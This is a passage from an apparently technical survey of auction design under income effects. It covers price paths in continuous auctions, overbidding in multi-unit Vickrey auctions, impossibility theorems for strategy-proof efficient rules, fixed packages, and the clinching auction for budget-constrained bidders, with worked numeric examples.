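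2. Now imagine raising every unfinished price to its lowest equilibrium level. The people who wanted a finished object still do, because its price hasn't changed, and they no longer want any of the objects that became dearer.
3. More than k people therefore want only the k finished objects at the lowest equilibrium prices. This is impossible at equilibrium prices.

The auction can't stop too early either, because the set of unfinished objects is always overdemanded. When prices move in steps, they can jump past the point where an object is finished, and the argument fails.

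Zhou and Serizawa object that there may be no price path that follows the auction's instructions. They use the three buyers from the example of the minimum-price rule. Buyer 1 values a at 3 and b at 1, buyer 2 values a at 1 and b at 3, and buyer 3's utility at price p is 2 − 2p from a and 2 − p from b.

When both objects are free, buyer 3 is indifferent between them, and the two together are overdemanded. If the auctioneer raises both prices at the same speed, buyer 3 immediately prefers b. Then only b is overdemanded, so only its price should rise. But as soon as b costs twice as much as a, buyer 3 is indifferent again and both prices should rise, so buyer 3 immediately prefers b again. Buyer 3 would have to switch infinitely often in any stretch of time, however short.

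In this case, the auctioneer could solve the problem by raising the price of b twice as fast as the price of a, which Morimoto and Serizawa's definition allows. But the auctioneer can't tell from a demand set that the right ratio is two, and for other buyers the ratio may change as prices rise.

Even with the right speeds, a computer simulation of a continuous auction may never finish. The simulation jumps from each change in demand to the next, and with linear utility the number of jumps is roughly proportional to the number of buyers and objects combined. Alaei, Jain and Malekian (2010), in *Competitive Equilibria in Two Sided Matching Markets with Non-transferable Utilities*, give an example with four buyers and three objects in which the simulation never ends. One buyer's utility oscillates faster and faster as prices approach a limit, so demand changes infinitely many times along the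 way. They acknowledge that the example is contrived, and it doesn't apply to buyers whose utility is linear up to a fixed budget, because each buyer can reach their budget only once per object.

### Solving smaller markets first

Alaei and colleagues avoid gradual price rises altogether. They prove two facts that link every market to smaller ones:

- A buyer's utility at the lowest equilibrium prices is the best they could get if the seller offered them the highest equilibrium prices of the market without them.
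- To find an object's highest equilibrium price, remove the object and let the buyers trade the rest at the lowest equilibrium prices. The price is the most that any buyer would then pay to have the missing object instead of what they got.

By using these facts in turn, one can reduce any market to trivial ones with no buyers or no objects. For buyer 1 in the example of the minimum-price rule, the calculation is:

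1. Remove buyer 1. The next two steps find the highest equilibrium prices for buyers 2 and 3.
2. To price a, remove a. Buyer 2 wins b and pays 2, which leaves buyer 2 with a utility of 1 and buyer 3 with 0. Buyer 2 would now accept a instead only if it were free, but buyer 3 would pay 1 for it. The highest price of a is therefore 1.
3. To price b, remove b. Buyers 2 and 3 would each pay at most 1 for a, so one of them gets it for 1 and both have a utility of 0. Buyer 2 would now pay 3 to have b instead, and buyer 3 would pay 2. The highest price of b is therefore 3.
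4. Offer buyer 1 these prices. Buyer 1 takes a for 1.

This is what buyer 1 pays under the minimum-price rule. The price of 3 for b is higher than its lowest equilibrium price of 2, but this doesn't matter because buyer 1 doesn't take b.

Each buyer pays the most that anyone else would pay for the object, given how well off the others are in the final outcome. This is very close to a Vickrey payment, but the generalized Vickrey rule measures the others' losses as if they had started with nothing.

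Alaei and colleagues apply their method to search advertising, where some advertisers pay per click and others pay each time their advertisement appears. An advertiser and the search engine may disagree about how often people will click. To charge a Vickrey payment per click, the search engine has to divide a payment per appearance by a click rate. If it uses the advertiser's estimate of that rate, the advertiser gains by exaggerating it. If it uses its own estimate and the advertiser disagrees, the advertiser may still gain by being dishonest.

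Under the minimum-price rule, the search engine sets one price per appearance for each slot and converts it to a price per click using its own estimate of the click rate. If the search engine expects 2% of people to click an advertisement, a slot that costs 10p per appearance costs that advertiser £5 per click. The advertiser compares such offers using the click rate they believe in. This belief is part of their preferences, so honest reporting is still the best strategy.

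The method's drawback is the number of smaller markets a computer must solve. A sale with 20 buyers and 20 objects requires more than 100 billion, even if each is solved only once. In Alaei and colleagues' version, buyers must also report their utility from every object at every price.

### Utility curves made of straight pieces

Much faster methods exist if the graph of each buyer's utility against the price of an object is made up of straight pieces. For example, a firm might pay the first £1 million from savings, borrow the next £4 million at an extra cost of 10p per pound, and be unable to pay more. Its graph has two straight pieces and then a sudden drop.

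As long as each buyer's utility for each object stays on one straight piece, an algorithm can work out how fast each price must rise relative to the others to keep buyers indifferent. For buyer 3 above, the slopes are 2 and 1, so the price of b must rise twice as fast. The algorithm can then jump to the point where a buyer reaches the end of a piece or starts to want something else. Balkanski, En and Faenza rely on such constant slopes to ensure that their algorithm finishes in *An Algorithm for the Assignment Game Beyond Additive Valuations* (2026). They credit Ahmet Alkan and David Gale with a 1990 algorithm for equilibrium prices, and Alkan with a 1992 version that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

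*Bidder optimal assignments for general utilities* (2013) proves that an outcome that is best for all bidders at once exists even when utility curves have sudden drops, such as the one at the end of the firm's credit, provided that utility always falls as the price rises. Its algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of bidders but exponential in the number of objects. In *An expressive mechanism for auctions on the web* (2015), Dütting, Henzinger and Weber achieve polynomial time for curves made of straight pieces with any number of different slopes and jumps. An earlier method by Gagan Aggarwal and colleagues required the same slope everywhere and allowed only one jump for each bidder and object.

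Bidders do best by reporting honestly in Dütting and colleagues' auction, as long as the reports meet a condition that rules out certain numerical coincidences. If a bidder's curve is smooth, the auctioneer can replace it with many short straight pieces and get approximately the right outcome. Dütting and colleagues show that the problem becomes computationally hard if bidders can express richer preferences.

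### Asking for single points on the curve

A seller may not need to know whole curves. Aziz (2026), in *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, counts how many questions of two kinds are enough to find the lowest equilibrium prices:

- How well off would you be with this object at this price?
- At what price would this object leave you exactly this well off?

Buyers can measure utility on any scale that ranks their options correctly. If utility falls continuously as prices rise, the number of questions for b buyers and m objects grows no faster than (b + m)⁵ log(2(b + m)).

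The result comes from a problem about dividing a cake so that nobody prefers another person's share. One step in the solution is to trim some of the pieces until everyone can have a favourite. Trimming a piece makes it less attractive, much like raising the price of an object, and trimming as little as possible corresponds to charging the lowest equilibrium prices.

The calculation would be easy if the seller already knew who should get what. The seller would start with free objects and work out how well off each buyer is with their own object. They would then raise each price to the most that any buyer would pay without becoming worse off, and repeat both steps until no price rises. In the example with prices of 1 and 2, buyer 1 should get a and buyer 2 should get b. When these are free, the three buyers' utilities are 3, 3 and 0. Buyer 3 would pay 1 for a and 2 for b, so the prices rise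 to 1 and 2. The calculation ends there because nobody would now pay more.

Since the seller doesn't know the right assignment, Aziz's algorithm does this for all possible assignments at once:

1. It rounds the prices and utilities it needs to ask about to a few common values, so that the same answers serve every assignment.
2. It takes the median of the estimates of each buyer's utility. A correct assignment never gives an estimate that is too low. After enough rounds, most assignments give estimates that are correct or too low for every buyer, so no median is too high.
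3. It tests whether the medians fit together as an equilibrium. If they don't, the test identifies a buyer whose median is too low.
4. At least half of the assignments have then underestimated this buyer's utility. The algorithm discards them and starts again with the rest.

The list at least halves each time, so even a huge number of assignments takes few repetitions. But the computer still has to go through the list. Aziz adds dummy buyers and objects until there are b + m of each, so a sale with 10 buyers and 10 objects starts with 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, assignments. Such a sale may also require millions of questions, so bidders would need software to answer them. The result puts a limit on how much bidders need to reveal, but the algorithm is not yet practical.

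### Comparing the methods

Demand sets are the easiest for bidders to report because they involve no numbers, but without linear utility the auctioneer can't determine from them how fast to raise each price. If bidders can describe their financing as a schedule of interest rates and limits, the method for piecewise linear utility is the most practical way to calculate the prices exactly.

| Method | What a bidder reports | When it finds the lowest equilibrium prices | Running time |
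| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact ascending auction | Demand set in each round | Linear utility, with all values multiples of the step | Finite number of rounds |
| Approximate ascending auction | One bid each time the auctioneer calls | Approximately, with linear utility; otherwise only if the step is small enough for the preferences | Finite, but longer for smaller steps |
| Continuous auction | Demand set at every moment | Any preferences for which the price path exists | Finite |
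| Solving smaller markets first | Whole utility curve for each object | Any continuous utility | Exponential in buyers and objects |
| 2013 method for general curves | Whole utility curve for each object | Curves with or without jumps, under the conditions that make honesty the best strategy | Polynomial in bidders, exponential in objects |
| Method for straight pieces | Slopes, kinks and jumps of each curve | Curves made of straight pieces, if any jumps avoid certain coincidences; approximately for smooth curves | Polynomial |
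| Questions about single points | Utilities at given prices, and prices for given utilities | Any continuous utility | Polynomial number of questions, factorial computing time |

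## When people want several objects

The minimum-price rule works for any income effects as long as nobody gets more than one object. But many buyers want several, such as a phone company that needs licences for different regions or a power retailer that buys many identical blocks of electricity. The Vickrey rule can handle these buyers if utility is linear in money. When there are income effects, what a buyer pays for one object changes how much they would pay for the next, and the seller usually has to give up either honest bidding or efficiency.

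### An honest auction with an inefficient result

In the example of two identical stalls, the Vickrey rule in units of utility was strategy-proof, but the winner could gain by reselling a stall. The same can happen when some buyers want only one unit. Suppose a seller has two identical units and knows that everyone's utility is v − p², as before. Buyer 1 values a first unit at 100 and a second at 30. Buyers 2 and 3 each want only one unit, and value it at 29 and 20 respectively.

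Buyer 1 gets both units, because 100 + 30 is more than 100 + 29. Without buyer 1, the others would have a total utility of 29 + 20 = 49, so buyer 1 pays £7, the amount that lowers buyer 1's utility by 49. That leaves buyer 1 with a utility of 130 − 49 = 81.

But if buyer 1 resells one unit to buyer 2 for £5, both gain. Buyer 1 has then paid a net £2 and has a utility of 100 − 4 = 96. Buyer 2's utility rises from 0 to 29 − 25 = 4, and the seller still has the £7. Any resale price between about £2.64 and £5.39 would benefit both buyers.

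Whether buyer 1 should have both units depends on what buyer 1 has paid. If the first unit costs buyer 1 an amount x, the most buyer 1 would then pay for the second is √(30 + x²) − x:

| Price of buyer 1's first unit | Willingness to pay for a second |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.48 |
| 1 | 4.57 |
| 2 | 3.83 |
| 4.47 | 2.60 |

Buyer 2 would pay £5.39 for a unit, so buyer 1 outbids buyer 2 for the second unit only if the first cost less than about 9p.

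### Bidding too much for later units

A seller who doesn't know the cost of money can run the usual multi-unit Vickrey auction in pounds. Everyone bids an amount for a first unit, an amount for a second, and so on. The highest bids win, and each winner pays the rival bids they displace, starting with the lowest.

In the example, buyers 2 and 3 bid £5.39 and £4.47, so buyer 1 can buy a first unit for £4.47 and a second for £5.39. After paying £4.47, buyer 1 would be willing to pay at most £2.60 for the second unit, and so should bid less than £5.39 for it. If buyer 3 did not bid, buyer 1's first unit would be free and the second would still cost £5.39. Buyer 1 would then want the second unit at that price and should bid more than £5.39 for it. Buyer 1 has no dominant strategy because the right bid for the second unit depends on the rivals' bids.

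However, there are limits to what a sensible buyer would bid. Baisa (2015), in *Overbidding and Inefficiencies in Multi-unit Vickrey Auctions for Normal Goods*, assumes that buyers want each further unit less than the one before, and that having more money never reduces their demand. His benchmark is the buyer's ordinary demand curve, which gives the number of units they would buy if every unit had the same price. Buyer 1 would buy two units at any price up to √10, or £3.16. Baisa proves that buyers should bid their true willingness to pay for a first unit. He also proves that, for later units, bidding below the demand curve is never better than bidding on it, and is sometimes worse.

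Bidding above the demand curve can make sense in a Vickrey auction because the first units cost the buyer less than the last. This is equivalent to paying the last unit's price for every unit and then receiving a refund. The refund gives the buyer more money, which makes them willing to buy more.

Baisa gives an example with two units in which overbidding causes waste. Bidder 1 has wealth of 100, and gets utility 2 from each unit plus the square root of the money left over. Bidder 2 has linear utility, and values a first unit at 30 and a second at either 20 or 30, with equal probability. Bidder 2 bids these values, so bidder 1 can buy a first unit for 20 or 30 and a second for 30. On bidder 1's demand curve, the second unit is worth 29.50. But bidder 1 wants two units if the first costs 20 and only one if it costs 30. The gain from buying the second unit when the first costs 20 is larger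 than the loss when it costs 30, so bidder 1 bids at least 30 for the second unit and always wins both. Half the time the two cost 60 in total, and bidder 1 would then prefer to sell one to bidder 2 for 30.

A uniform-price auction, in which every unit sells at the highest losing bid, is also inefficient in this example, although Baisa argues that it would be efficient. Bidders have a reason to bid too little for later units, since a losing bid can set the price of the units they win. Here both would bid nothing for a second unit, and each would get one unit for free. Having paid nothing, bidder 1 would then pay up to 36 for a second unit, and bidder 2 would sell its unit for anything above 30.

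### How large the waste can be

The overbidding also has an upper limit. Baisa and Essig Aberg (2021), in *Quantifying the Inefficiency of Multi-unit Auctions for Normal Goods*, show that nobody should bid more for a unit than they would pay for it if all their earlier units were free. Buyer 1's bid for a second unit should be between £3.16 and £5.48.

The range is narrow if income effects are small. Let k be the most that an extra pound can raise anyone's willingness to pay for another unit, so k = 0 when utility is linear. If nobody pays more than £1 for a unit, the range for the q-th unit is at most k(q − 1) pounds wide. The range widens for later units because the total the buyer may have paid for the earlier ones can vary more.

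Baisa and Essig Aberg use these limits to bound the inefficiency. They measure it by the total gain that buyers and sellers would make if a perfectly competitive resale market opened after the auction. They don't assume that bidders predict each other's behaviour, only that nobody makes a bid that is dominated by another. With M units, the largest possible loss is the sum of

(M − j)k / (1 − jk)

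over j from 1 to M − 1, if k is less than 1/M. For larger k, it is M − 1.

Suppose a government sells ten identical licences, and no firm would pay more than £1 million for any of them. If k is 0.01, the loss is at most about £470,000. If firms pay 5% interest on whatever they spend beyond their own funds, k is about 0.048 and the bound rises to £2.6 million. This is the worst case across all preferences with that k, and Baisa and Essig Aberg show that the bound is lower if the seller knows that firms borrow in this way.

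In the worst case, one bidder bids as though the early units will be free, and a rival with linear utility bids almost as much for every unit. The first bidder wins everything at nearly full price and is then short of money. Suppose two bidders value each of three units at 1, and one has only 1 in cash and borrows the rest at interest rate r. If this bidder wins all three for 3, they would accept as little as 1/(1 + r) each for two of them. The rival would pay 1 for each, so the lost gains from trade are 2r/(1 + r), or about 0.10 at 5% interest.

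These bounds favour the Vickrey auction over its main competitors. In a uniform-price auction, the worst-case loss is M − 1 even if everyone's utility is linear. A bidder who values all ten licences at £1 million may bid nothing for nine of them, hoping to keep the price down, and lose those nine to a firm that has almost no use for them. In an auction where winners pay their own bids, the worst case also doesn't shrink with k.

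### A rule for bidders who differ in one number

A different rule might do better than the Vickrey auction. Baisa (2019), in *Efficient Multi-unit Auctions for Normal Goods*, shows that with two bidders and any number of identical units, there is a strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational rule without subsidies. The result assumes that income effects are not negative and that the seller knows each bidder's utility function except for one number, the bidder's type. It also assumes that a higher type means a higher demand for every unit.

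Baisa finds the assignment and the payments together, by starting with an arbitrary rule and improving it:

1. Describe the rule by its cut-offs, which are the lowest types that win a first unit, a second unit and so on against each possible rival.
2. Find the prices that make honest reporting optimal with these cut-offs. The price of each unit is what a bidder exactly at the cut-off would pay for it, after paying for the earlier units.
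3. At these prices, work out which bidder would pay more for each unit. This gives new cut-offs.

The new cut-offs require new prices, which may require a different assignment. But if the cut-offs come out unchanged, the rule is both strategy-proof and efficient. Baisa uses a fixed-point theorem to prove that such cut-offs exist, though there may be more than one set.

He works out an example with two units. A bidder of type θ values a first unit at θ and a second at 0.9θ, has θ in cash, and pays 100% interest on anything spent beyond that. Under the rule, a bidder's first unit costs about 0.70 times the rival's type, and the second costs the rival's type.

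If the types are 10 and 8, the higher bidder can buy one unit for 5.62 and a second for 8. After paying 5.62, this bidder would pay at most 6.69 for the second unit, so each bidder gets one. If borrowing were free, the higher bidder would value a second unit at 9 and get both.

The price of 5.62 comes from a bidder who is only just strong enough to win a unit. Against a rival of type 5.62, the bidder of type 8 would pay 3.95 for a first unit and would then be willing to pay at most 5.62 for the second. The rival would also be willing to pay at most 5.62 for that unit, so neither could gain by selling it to the other.

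Baisa also finds a rule for two units and any number of bidders, provided that they all have the same utility function apart from their types. Oddly, an extra competitor can help a bidder to win under this rule, as the buyers in the first example illustrate. If buyer 3 is absent and buyer 1's first unit is free, buyer 1 wants the second unit too, and buyer 2 gets nothing. If buyer 3 takes part, buyer 1's first unit costs £4.47, buyer 1 no longer wants a second, and buyer 2 gets it. Baisa proves that with two units and three or more bidders, every rule that meets the four requirements sometimes has this effect. His method for two bidders relies on cut-offs that rise whenever a rival's demand does, so it doesn't carry over to larger auctions.

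### Why a second unknown is too many

These rules stop working if the seller knows slightly less about the bidders. Suppose two bidders compete for two identical units and have strictly positive income effects. Each bidder privately knows how much they would pay for a first unit, as before, but now also whether their demand is steep or flat. Of two people who would pay the same for a first unit, the one with flat demand would pay more for a second. Baisa proves that any strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational rule then sometimes costs the seller money.

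The proof considers a bidder 1 who is on the border between winning one unit and winning none:

1. Strategy-proofness means that the price of bidder 1's first unit depends only on bidder 2's report. At the border, this price equals bidder 1's willingness to pay.
2. Efficiency requires bidder 2 to be willing to pay exactly the same amount for a second unit, after paying for a first. Otherwise one of them could sell the unit to the other at a profit.
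3. Now suppose that bidder 1's demand is flat instead of steep, while bidder 1's willingness to pay for a first unit is unchanged. Bidder 1 has become a stronger competitor for the second unit, so bidder 2 must pay more for a first.
4. Bidder 2 then has less money left and would pay less for a second unit. The two amounts can't be equal in both cases.

If the assignment were always efficient, bidder 1 could get a first unit for less by exaggerating how much they want a second. The exaggeration makes bidder 2 pay more, which lowers bidder 2's competing bid. This can't happen if nobody wants a second unit, or if utility is linear, because then bidder 2's payment doesn't affect what they would pay next.

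The result holds even if only one bidder's steepness is private. Allowing a wider range of preferences can't restore the rule, because it gives bidders more ways to lie. To avoid the result, a seller would have to know the whole shape of every bidder's demand apart from one number.

### Different objects

When the objects differ, a single bidder who wants more than one of them can be enough to prevent any rule from having all the desired properties. Kazumura and Serizawa (2016), in *Efficiency and strategy-proofness in object assignment problems with multi-demand preferences*, start from the setting where the minimum-price rule works, with more people than objects and every possible preference for a single object. They then add one preference under which a person holding any one object would prefer some larger set that includes it. With this addition, no rule can be efficient, strategy-proof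 and individually rational and also never pay people who get nothing. This is true for any added preference of this kind, even one with linear utility.

Their proof builds the other people's preferences around the added one. In their example, persons 1 and 3 have linear utility, and person 2 has no use for a second object:

| Person | Willingness to pay for a | For b | For both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
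| 1 | 20 | 18 | 40 |
| 2 | 41 | 12 | 41 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Person 2's preferences change sharply with money. Person 2 finds a at 9 as good as b at 10, and finds b for free as good as no object and a gift of 3. Suppose that a rule did meet all the requirements:

1. Person 2 must get an object. Otherwise person 2 would pay 41 for a, and whoever held it would accept 40 or less to give up everything they have.
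2. The prices that person 1 faces can't depend on person 1's own report. To find them, replace person 1 with somebody who wants only one object. Morimoto and Serizawa's uniqueness theorem then applies, so the rule must charge the lowest equilibrium prices. Someone who mainly wants a would get it for 9, and someone who mainly wants b would get it for 10.
3. The real person 1 faces the same prices. Person 1 can't have both objects, because person 2 gets one, and prefers a at 9 to b at 10. So person 1 buys a for 9, and person 2 gets b for at most 12.
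4. The seller has at most 21. But person 1 would pay 29 for both objects together, and person 2 would give up b for a full refund and a gift of 3. The seller would then have 26, and nobody would be worse off.

The example relies on person 2 having unusual preferences. Starting with no object, person 2 would pay 41 for a, but only 10 after a gift of 1. Few real bidders would value a licence so much less after a small windfall. This proof would not apply if the seller could rule out negative income effects. However, Baisa's proof assumes only positive income effects, and it covers identical units, a case Kazumura and Serizawa leave open.

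### When bundles are either acceptable or not

Some bidders who want several objects cause no such trouble. A broadcaster may be able to operate on any of several frequency bands and benefit equally from each. A firm may need a plot of a certain size for a factory and have no use for less or more land. Such a bidder sorts bundles into acceptable and unacceptable and would pay the same for every acceptable one.

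These bidders can only win or lose, so the generalized Vickrey rule is strategy-proof for them, as it is for buyers of a single object. *Pareto efficient combinatorial auctions* shows that it is also efficient if nobody has negative income effects. If bidders may have any linear preference of this kind, no other rule meets the four requirements.

An example from the paper shows why the direction of the income effect matters. Person 1 has linear utility and would pay £3.90 for objects a and b together, but nothing for either alone. Persons 2 and 3 each need one object and would pay £2 for it. The rule gives persons 2 and 3 an object each. Each pays £3.90 − £2 = £1.90, so the seller collects £3.80.

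Suppose the seller took the objects back from persons 2 and 3 and sold them to person 1 for £3.90. Persons 2 and 3 would each want their £1.90 back, plus compensation for losing a bargain. If their utility is linear, they need 10p each, which leaves the seller with £3.70, less than the £3.80 it had before. If they have positive income effects, they need more than 10p, because the bargain has made them better off and better-off people ask more to give up an object. But if every extra pound lowers their willingness to pay by £3, each needs only 2.5p, and the seller gains by ending up with £3.85. With at least three people and two objects, and no restriction on income effects, no rule can meet all four requirements for bidders like these.

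This solution requires that bidders have no intermediate preferences. Suppose that person 1 would pay 5 for both objects. Persons 2 and 3 each want only one object and would pay 3 for a or 4 for b. They have positive income effects, so they find a at 3 as good as b at 4 but prefer b at 2 to a at 1. The rule might give person 2 object a for 1. If person 2 instead claimed that only b was acceptable, the rule would give them b for 2, which they prefer.

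The paper proves that no rule can meet all four requirements if even one preference of this sort is added to the linear acceptable-or-not preferences and there are at least four people, or three when there are only two objects. So a seller can use the generalized Vickrey rule for bidders who sort bundles into two classes, and the minimum-price rule for bidders who want one object, but no rule meets all four requirements if both kinds may come to the same auction.

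### Fixing the packages in advance

The seller can also allow the full range of preferences and restrict the outcomes. *Constrained efficiency and strategy-proofness in package assignment problems with money* (Shinozaki and Serizawa, 2025) studies a seller who divides the objects into packages before the auction and allows each person at most one. Each package then counts as a single object, so the seller can charge the lowest equilibrium prices for packages and keep all the guarantees of the minimum-price rule.

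The result is efficient only in a limited sense, which Shinozaki and Serizawa call constrained efficiency. Another outcome can be better only if it assigns the objects in a way the rule never does. They prove that selling fixed packages at the lowest equilibrium prices is the only way to meet six requirements: constrained efficiency, selling every object, equal treatment of equals, strategy-proofness, individual rationality and no subsidy. This holds if people may have any preferences in which their willingness to pay for a bundle is the sum of their willingness to pay for its parts.

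Under this restriction, a rule with two fixed packages uses only six of the 1,024 ways to divide up to five objects among three people. The theorem also doesn't determine which packages to choose. In the example of buyers 1, 2 and 3, the seller could offer the two units separately, with a limit of one per person, and buyers 1 and 2 would each pay £4.47. Or the seller could offer the units as a pair, which buyer 1 would get for £5.39. Both outcomes happen to be efficient, because buyer 1 would pay only £2.60 for a second unit in the first case and has paid little enough to want both units in the second.

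If buyers 2 and 3 valued a unit at 90 and 80 instead, selling the units as a pair would be a mistake. Buyer 1 would get both for £9.49 and would then gladly sell one for £2, while buyer 2 would pay more than £9 for it. Limiting each buyer to one unit would be a mistake if buyers 2 and 3 had hardly any use for one. The seller must choose the packages without seeing the bids, because a choice that depended on the bids would give buyers a reason to lie.

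Many governments already sell spectrum this way. Shinozaki and Serizawa cite the British, Dutch, Italian and Danish auctions of third-generation mobile licences, and more recent ones in Finland, Hong Kong, Poland and South Korea. The usual reason is to make collusion harder, and the theorem provides another. The theorem also implies that two other common restrictions are incompatible with the six requirements: a cap of three licences per bidder, in any combination, and a set of licences reserved for new entrants.

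### When equilibrium prices exist

With one object per person, equilibrium prices always exist. When people want several objects, such prices may not exist, even if everyone's utility is linear in money. Suppose one person would pay 3 for a and b together but nothing for either alone, and another would pay 2 for either object but no more for both. If the first person gets both objects, their prices add up to at most 3, so at least one costs less than 2 and the second person wants it. If the second person gets one object, the other is left over and must be free. The pair then costs at most 2, so the first person wants it.

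The problem here is that the first person sees the objects as complements. Elizabeth Baldwin and her co-authors (2023) showed that income effects do not prevent equilibrium as long as the objects are net substitutes. Objects are net substitutes if a person never drops one because the price of another rises, provided they receive enough money to stay as well off as before. This compensation removes the income effect, so the condition concerns only how people swap objects at a given level of utility. Thành Nguyen and Rakesh Vohra (2024) work with a related condition called single improvement. With linear utility, it means that anyone who could improve on their bundle could do so by adding one object, dropping one, or swapping one for another.

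Whether equilibrium prices exist doesn't determine whether a good rule exists. In the example with no equilibrium, the Vickrey rule sells both objects to the first person for 2. This outcome is efficient, and nobody has a reason to lie. When the objects are identical and each additional unit is worth less to a person than the one before, equilibrium prices always exist, but Baisa's impossibility theorem still applies.

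As Shinozaki and Serizawa point out, rules that choose equilibrium outcomes are efficient but generally not strategy-proof once people want several objects. Suppose that only buyers 1 and 2 compete for the two identical units. At any price below £3.16, buyer 1 wants both units and buyer 2 wants one, so the lowest equilibrium price is £3.16. Each buyer gets one unit at that price. If buyer 1 claims to want only one unit, the price falls to zero, and buyer 1 still gets one unit.

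## Fixed budgets and rising costs of money

Many bidders have a fixed budget, such as an advertising agency with $1 million for a campaign. Their utility is linear in money up to the budget, and they can't pay more. Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan (2012), in *Multi-unit auctions with budget limits*, remark that budgets often don't match what a firm could afford, and seem to come partly from risk control and partly from internal administration. Other bidders can always spend more, but each extra dollar costs them more than the last. A standard auction often works tolerably well for these bidders, but fixed budgets can require a different rule when the seller has several units.

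### Why capping the bid fails for several units

In a second-price auction of one object, a bidder with a budget should bid the smaller of their value and their budget. The same trick doesn't work for several units. Suppose a firm values each of two identical licences at £10 million and has £12 million. If it caps its values at its budget, it reports £10 million for one licence and £12 million for both. Here is how the firm does in a Vickrey auction against two possible rivals (in £ million):

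| Rival's bids | Firm caps its report at 12 | Firm reports 20 for both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 for one licence, nothing for a second | Wins one for free and gains 10 | Wins both for 8 and gains 12 |
| 8 for each of two licences | Wins one for 8 and gains 2 | Wins both for 16, which it can't pay |

In the capped report, the second licence is worth only £2 million, as if the first had used up £10 million of the budget. Against the first rival, the firm gets one licence free, so it would pay £9 million for the second. The rival would accept that price, so this outcome is also inefficient. No report is best against both rivals, because the firm must bid more than £8 million for a second licence to beat one of them and less than £8 million to stay within its budget against the other.

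### The clinching auction

Dobzinski and colleagues study buyers who value every unit equally and have a budget for the total. They adapt an auction by the economist Lawrence Ausubel, in which buyers win units one at a time at different prices:

1. The price per unit rises from zero. As long as it is below a buyer's value, the buyer wants as many units as their remaining money will buy.
2. If the other buyers together want fewer units than are left, the buyer "clinches" the difference, which means winning those units immediately at the current price.
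3. The buyer's budget falls by the amount paid, and the price goes on rising until buyers want no more units than are left.

Suppose a government sells three identical licences. Firm A values each at £70 million and has £60 million. Firm B values each at £80 million and has £105 million. Amounts are in £ million, and the table shows what each firm can afford just after the price passes each level:

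| Price | A can afford | B can afford | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2 | 5 | A leaves one of the three licences. B clinches it for 20 and has 85 left. |
| 30 | 1 | 2 | A leaves one of the two remaining licences. B clinches it for 30 and has 55 left. |
| 55 | 1 | 0 | B can't afford the last licence, so A gets it for 55. |

B pays £50 million for two licences and A pays £55 million for one. This is efficient, because the seller has sold everything and nobody can afford to buy a licence from somebody who values it less. B would like A's licence, but has only £55 million left, and A wouldn't sell for less than £70 million.

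If the seller knows the budgets, a firm's reported value determines only when it drops out and does not affect the auction before then. The firm gains on each licence it clinches at a price below its true value and loses on each one it clinches above it, so it does best to stay in until the price reaches that value. The auction is therefore strategy-proof.

### Why budgets must be public

With budgets, many different outcomes can be efficient. Selling all three licences to B for £105 million would be efficient too, for example. But Dobzinski and colleagues prove that with two buyers, known budgets and different values, only the clinching auction is deterministic, strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational without costing the seller money. (The result leaves out some coincidences, such as equal budgets for a single unit.) The proof deals with one unit at a time. In the example, A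 has £20 million for each of the three licences:

1. If either firm's value were below £20 million, the firm with the higher value could afford to buy everything at that price, and efficiency would require it to get everything. So no firm can get licences for less than £20 million each when both values are higher. Otherwise, a firm with a value just below £20 million could gain by claiming more.
2. B must get at least one licence. If A got all three, it would pay its whole £60 million, and strategy-proofness would give A the same deal at any value above £20 million. But if A's value were £25 million, B would buy a licence from A.
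3. B gets a licence as soon as its value passes £20 million, so that is the price of its first one. This leaves two licences and firms with £60 million and £85 million, and the argument starts again with a price of £30 million.

A rule for private budgets would have to be strategy-proof when budgets are public too, so it would have to give the clinching outcome for any budgets the firms report. A could then gain by claiming to have £66 million. B would clinch its licences at £22 million and £33 million, leaving it with only £50 million, so A would get the last licence for £50 million instead of £55 million. As in Baisa's impossibility proof, the lie makes a rival pay more and so compete less for the next unit. Dobzinski and colleagues conclude that no deterministic rule can meet the requirements for two or more units when budgets are private. The result covers any number of buyers, since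 one can always add buyers with no money and no use for the units.

Each requirement matters. If the seller could lose money overall, it could get around the budgets by paying the losers instead of charging the winners. *Multi-unit Auctions with Budget-constrained Bidders*, by Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, gives a strategy-proof auction for private budgets when the seller can leave units unsold. Its revenue approaches the maximum as each buyer's budget becomes small relative to that maximum.

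Random outcomes can also help. *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (Bhattacharya, Conitzer and colleagues, 2009) finds that when the good is divisible, buyers can gain from misreporting their budgets only by overstating them. It uses this result to design a randomized rule that is efficient and gives buyers no reason to lie. But *Auctions with Heterogeneous Items and Budget Limits* (Dütting, Henzinger and Starnberger, 2012) proves that if buyers have separate values for different goods, even a randomized rule with public budgets can't meet the requirements.

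The clinching auction does reasonably well on revenue if no buyer dominates. Dobzinski and colleagues compare it with a monopolist who knows all values and budgets, can sell fractions of a unit, and sets one price per unit. With m units and n buyers, the auction raises at least

(1 − β) m / (m + n)

of the monopolist's revenue, where β is the largest share of the sales that goes to one buyer under the monopolist's price. With 100 units, 10 buyers and a largest share of 20%, this is 73%. Revenue can be much lower when there are few units per buyer. If there are as many units as buyers, and all have the same budget and very high values, each buyer pays only half their budget for a unit.

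Dobzinski and colleagues also describe a much simpler rule for a divisible good that is worth far more than anyone can pay. Every buyer pays their whole budget and gets a share of the good equal to their share of the total budget. With budgets of £60 and £40, neither buyer gains by hiding money if the richer one values the whole good at £250 or more and the poorer one at £167 or more, because the last pound each pays buys more than a pound's worth of the good.

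### First-price and second-price sales

With only one object, the second-price auction is strategy-proof even if budgets are private. However, Che and Gale (1998), in *Standard Auctions with Financially Constrained Bidders*, show that when bidders have absolute spending limits, the first-price auction has higher expected revenue and total value.

When bidders have fixed budgets, a first-price auction can raise more revenue than a second-price auction, because bidders bid less than the object is worth to them and so run into their budgets less often. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between £0 and £100, and each has a budget of £50. In a first-price auction, they would bid half their values even without budgets. Nobody wants to bid more than £50, so the budgets change nothing, and average revenue is £33.33. In a second-price auction, everyone with a value above £50 has to bid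 £50, which reduces average revenue to £29.17.

A quarter of the time, both bidders in the second-price auction bid £50 and a coin toss decides who wins. The object may then go to the bidder who values it less. The loser can't buy it from the winner afterwards, because the winner wants more than £50 for it and the loser has only £50.

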